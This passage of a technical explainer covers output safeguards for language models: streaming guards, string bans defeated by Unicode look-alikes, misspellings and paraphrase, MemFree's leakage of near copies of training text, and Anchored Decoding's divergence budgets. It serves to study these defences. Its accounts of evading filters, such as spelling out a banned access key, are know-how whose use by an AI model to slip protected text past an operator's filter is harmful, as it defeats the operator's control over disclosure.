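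Incremental encoding can be extremely reliable. *TokTier* compared implementations for 11 families of tokenizers and found 558 mismatches in about 42 billion comparisons. Every saved mismatch occurred because the two implementations used different versions of the Unicode character data.

In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), developers can attach the training labels for a streaming guard to token positions or, for a guard with a different tokenizer, to stretches of decoded text. The finished guard still reads tokens. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) builds on a small Qwen3.5 model, uses that model's tokenizer, and scores every prefix of the reply in one pass.

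The guard in *PGuard* (2026) has no tokenizer because it reads the writing model's internal states. This avoids encoding the text twice, but ties the guard to that model's segmentation. If unusual tokens can hide the refusal signal from a probe, they might also mislead a guard that reads the same internal states, though Wolf and colleagues didn't test this. ByteSampler often follows several possible token sequences at once near the end of the text, so such a guard would have to wait until the tokens are settled. A model retrained to write bytes has different internal states, so its guard would probably need retraining too.

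### The guard's own errors

For a guard that reads text with its own tokenizer, the score depends only on the text:

score = guard(encode(text)), with the guard's own encoding

If a token sampler and a byte sampler produce the same reply, the guard receives the same tokens and gives the same score. Exact byte-level sampling is designed to preserve the model's probabilities, so it produces harmful replies about as often as token sampling does, and the guard misses about as many.

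Some of Qwen3Guard's errors come from disagreement over what counts as harmful. Operators can treat text it labels "controversial" as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading). The strict reading raised the largest streaming version's F1 score from 75.5 to 85.7 on one public set of prompts but lowered it from 80.3 to 74.0 on another.

Wolf and colleagues ran into such errors when they used a guard, Meta's Llama Guard 3, to judge their own experiments. In one comparison, it rated 32.5% of a model's replies unsafe, while a different classifier rated 13.0% unsafe. A person read 56 replies that Llama Guard had called unsafe and found that only 39 were harmful answers to the request. Llama Guard also called 73% of broken replies (such as a single repeated token) unsafe, although they contained nothing harmful.

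## Banned meaning in unbanned words

A complete mask keeps every listed string out of the output, whether the software samples tokens or bytes. The reader may still get what the operator wanted to withhold, because the model can write it in other bytes. Some of these versions look identical to the banned text on the screen, while others don't share a single word with it:

| Variation | Example | What can catch it |
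|---|---|---|
| Same character, stored differently | "é" as one code point or two | Unicode normalization |
| Look-alike letters | Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" | a table of look-alikes |
| Misspelling | "kettel" | a rule that tolerates small differences |
| Paraphrase or translation | "the thing you boil water in" | no rule about strings |

### Text that looks the same

Unicode has two ways to write "é", and they look the same on the screen. One is a single code point (Unicode's number for a character), with the bytes C3 A9. The other is a plain "e" followed by a separate accent, with the bytes 65 CC 81. Because the bytes differ, a ban on one form doesn't match the other.

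Unicode normalization converts such variants to a single form. NFC uses the combined character where there is one, and NFD always separates the accent. If the operator applies the same form to the ban list and the text being checked, both versions of "café" match. Two stricter forms, NFKC and NFKD, also replace characters such as the full-width letters of East Asian typography with ordinary ones.

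A filter that acts during generation can build both encodings of "é" into its matching automaton. After "caf", one path matches the bytes C3 A9 and another matches 65 CC 81, and either completes the match. In a longer word the two paths can rejoin after the accented letter, so each accent adds only a few states. Banning "cafe" while allowing "café" is harder because an accent may still follow the "e", so the filter has to wait for the next character, as it does with rules about whole words.

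Normalization doesn't merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", because turning one into the other would damage Russian text. The Unicode Consortium publishes a separate table of easily confused characters, which a filter can use to replace each character with a common representative before looking for a match. This causes some false matches. For example, a ban on the English word "cop" would also block the Russian word "сор" ("litter"), which looks the same.

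### Misspelling, paraphrase and translation

A filter can also block strings that differ slightly from a banned one, but this works much better for long strings than for short ones. If a rule for "bad" allows one wrong letter, it also blocks "bat", "bed", "had" and "sad". A rule for a 50-word passage could allow several wrong words and hardly ever block anything else, because few other texts are that similar. But a version with one more change than the rule allows still gets through.

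Listing the variants of a passage is impractical. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count more than 10¹² versions of a 50-token text that differ from it in at most two tokens, given a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Most are nonsense that a model would never write, but a list would need to include the plausible ones, and nobody knows in advance which those are.

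A string rule can't catch a paraphrase or translation that doesn't contain the banned string. If the banned string is the name of an unreleased phone, a sentence about "the model they are announcing in June" may reveal just as much. The same sentence is harmless if the announcement is already public, so its bytes alone don't determine whether the filter should block it. A trained classifier can take meaning and context into account, but it makes mistakes.

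### MemFree and the copying of training text

Researchers have measured this problem best for models that reproduce their training text, because they can compare the output with the original.

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter called MemFree decoding. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token and the nine before it appear in sequence in the training data. If they do, MemFree masks the token and the model uses another one.

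The training data in their main test was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. To search it quickly, they stored its ten-token sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one that isn't there. Theirs used roughly ten bits per stored sequence, for a false-positive rate of about 1%. Because models mostly memorize repeated text, they included only sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile, which reduced the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6.

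They then prompted GPT-Neo 6B, an open model trained on the Pile, with the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and generated the next 50. Without a filter, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for more than 12,000 passages. With MemFree, it did so for only four, which were not in the Bloom filter because they occur fewer than ten times in the Pile.

Many near copies got past MemFree. A ban on ten-token sequences allows nine copied tokens in a row, so five changes are enough to get a 50-token passage past it. Most outputs in the test needed fewer than five. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.75 as a copy. With MemFree on, the average score stayed around 0.6 for every model size they tested.

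The model got past the filter by accident. When the mask removed the most likely token, the model used the next most likely one, which was often a small variation such as "&" for "and", and then continued with the memorized text. Ippolito and colleagues saw the same thing in GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Some of its suggestions differed from the original only in capitals, spacing or a small error. When the user's code followed an unusual style, Copilot could also reproduce memorized code in that style.

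MemFree was a token-level ban because it compared token IDs, so a single non-canonical token broke a match even if the text was the same. Comparing token IDs also made the strictness of the ban depend on the language. GPT-Neo's vocabulary comes from English text, so a common word in another language may take several tokens, and ten tokens may be only a few words. In one dataset with English and Russian versions, 27.4% of the English reference texts contained a banned sequence, compared with 99.6% of the Russian ones. A rule that counts characters would not depend on the tokenizer in this way.

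More recent measurements also find many near copies. Cooper and colleagues call a passage extractable if a model, given its beginning, has at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing the rest. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, 1.42% of passages were extractable word for word and 2.57% if small differences were allowed. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage exactly. Two near copies had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%. If a filter discarded only the exact copy and drew again, the chance of getting one of those two would be

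(0.148 + 0.067) / (1 − 0.143) ≈ 0.25

The filter would therefore turn some of the exact copies into near copies.

A model can produce a near copy of a passage without having memorized it, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore compares the passage's probability with the probabilities of similar passages that the model never saw in training, and counts the passage as extracted only if its probability is clearly higher.

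### A budget for divergence

*Anchored Decoding* uses two models instead of a list of banned strings. The "risky" model is capable but was probably trained on copyrighted books, while the "safe" model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The output follows the risky model as far as a budget allows.

The budget limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the output uses probabilities p and the safe model's are s, then

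D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / s(x)), with the sum over all possible next tokens x

The result is in nats and is zero if the two sets are identical. It is large when the output gives high probability to a token that is unlikely under the safe model. This happens at almost every step when the risky model reproduces a book that the safe model wasn't trained on.

At each step, the software does the following:

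1. It runs both models to get their next-token probabilities.
2. If the risky model's divergence from the safe model is within the current allowance, it uses the risky model's probabilities unchanged.
3. Otherwise it mixes the two. The probability of each token becomes proportional to s(x)¹⁻ʷ × r(x)ʷ, where r is the risky model's probability and w is as large as the allowance permits.
4. It draws a token and carries any unspent allowance over to later steps.

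The allowance starts lower if the prompt looks memorized, because copying tends to begin early in the output. The divergences at each step add up, so an allowance of k nats per token limits the average divergence of a T-token reply to kT.

Suppose the risky model gives the next word of a memorized passage a probability of 99%, and the safe model gives it 1%. The risky model's probabilities diverge from the safe model's by about 4.5 nats. If the mixture can diverge by only 1.5 nats, it gives the word a probability of about 47%. After 20 such words in a row, the chance that the output still follows the passage is about one in three million, compared with 82% for the risky model alone. The mixture also makes near copies less likely if the safe model gives them a low probability, even though nobody has listed them.

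### What the bytes add

Mixing two models token by token requires a shared vocabulary. The researchers tested six pairs, made from three risky models and two safe ones, and only one pair shared a tokenizer. They had trained that pair's safe model, TinyComma 1.8B, with Llama 3.1's tokenizer for this purpose. For the other five pairs, they used ByteSampler to convert both models' token probabilities into byte probabilities and applied the budget to those.

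The researchers prompted the models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the output with the real continuations. They combined six measures of overlap, some for exact runs and some for near copies, into a single score, which is the share of the difference between the risky and the safe model that a method removes. Anchored Decoding reached their threshold of 75% in all six model pairs, while MemFree reached it in one.

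The pair in which MemFree succeeded was the one with a shared tokenizer, and there its banned sequences were made of tokens. In the other five they were made of bytes, with four bytes for each token, so a ban on three tokens became a ban on 12 bytes. The next table gives the average length, in characters, of the longest run that the output shared with the original. Llama 3.1 70B is the risky model in both columns:

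| Method | Tokens (with TinyComma 1.8B) | Bytes (with Comma 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky model, no filter | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| MemFree, shortest sequences | 14.2 | 32.5 |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 5 and k = 2 | 19.7 | 17.1 |
| Safe model alone | 9.5 | 8.9 |

The byte-level ban in this comparison was incomplete. A complete ban on every 12-byte sequence in a novel would leave no shared run longer than 11 bytes, but the average here was 32 characters. The researchers didn't have the risky models' training data, so they built the ban list from passages that a search tool retrieved, one for each prompt. Missing passages probably explain some of the copying, but they may not explain the gap between the columns, since a list built the same way worked much better with tokens. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a complete byte-level ban would work.

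Where MemFree succeeded, it removed about 90% of the difference in copying, compared with about 80% for Anchored Decoding at k = 5. But banning every three-token sequence in a passage also bans many ordinary phrases. When the models wrote short biographies, 37% of the claims were correct with MemFree and 53% with Anchored Decoding. MemFree scored 3.2 out of 5 for fluency, and Anchored Decoding scored 4.0. When MemFree banned five-token sequences instead, it removed only about half of the difference in copying.

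The reduction in copying comes from the budget, since the method passed the threshold with both tokens and bytes. Bytes give two models with different tokenizers a common alphabet, so an operator can choose a safe model without first training one to match. They also slow generation. The token version ran about 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone. Byte-level sampling from the risky model is already slow, and the byte version ran 1.5 times slower than that. It also took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte because it had to examine the whole prompt byte by byte. Without that step, the first byte took 0.19 seconds.

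### What the budget guarantees

The reduction in copying was measured, but the mathematical guarantee behind it is much weaker than it sounds. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, considers a model that always writes one passage. This model's divergence from the safe model is −ln s(passage), where s(passage) is the probability that the safe model gives the whole passage. A budget at least that large can't rule the passage out, because a model that always writes it would stay within the budget.

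In one setting that the researchers used, three nats per token over 200 tokens gives a budget of 600 nats. That is enough to permit all 758 of the 64-token protected passages that Vijayavallabh tested, and the median passage needed only 205 nats. Even at half a nat per token, the guarantee allows a typical 50-token stretch to appear with a probability of up to 63%. In tests on nine pairs of models, near-verbatim copying began only at budgets too large for the guarantee to rule anything out. Small budgets prevented such copying in practice, but the output was then hard to distinguish from the safe model's own.

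Vijayavallabh also analyses a simpler method, which draws n complete replies from the safe model and picks the best. No reply, however long, can become more than n times as likely as it was under the safe model. This is a strong guarantee, but the output can only be as good as the best of the n replies.

Anchored Decoding also never reduces the probability of a protected passage to zero, because the safe model gives every text some probability. It can suppress rare facts, since the safe model gives those a low probability too. It isn't designed for protected text that the user pastes into the prompt. In a small test, it reduced the reuse of characters' names from well-known novels, but the researchers left translation for later work.

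### When the exact string is the harm

Ippolito and colleagues call defences against verbatim copying "necessary but not sufficient". For some bans, though, the operator needs to stop little or nothing beyond the exact string.

An access key for a web service can't be paraphrased, and it doesn't work with several wrong characters. But masking only the last character is not enough, as with a password, because a user could guess it. A model could also spell the key out in words or put spaces between its characters, so the ban protects better against accidental disclosure than against a user trying to extract the key.

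Markup is another case. If a program treats a tag in the model's output as an instruction, only text that the program recognizes as that tag can trigger the instruction. The ban has to cover every variation of the tag that the program accepts. Many programs ignore capitalization in tags, for example, so the filter should ignore it too.

Banning names has more mixed results. A misspelled name or a description may still identify the person or product, but an exact ban is enough for a company that has promised not to print a name before a certain date. If a publisher has asked a service not to reproduce a fixed passage, an exact ban can also guarantee that the passage won't appear, though blocking near copies requires a different tool.

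A divergence budget can't give that guarantee, and a ban only covers listed passages, but an operator can use both. Anchored Decoding already applies settings such as temperature to each model's probabilities before it mixes them, and it can apply a mask at the same step. The banned token or byte then has zero probability in both models and in any mixture of them.
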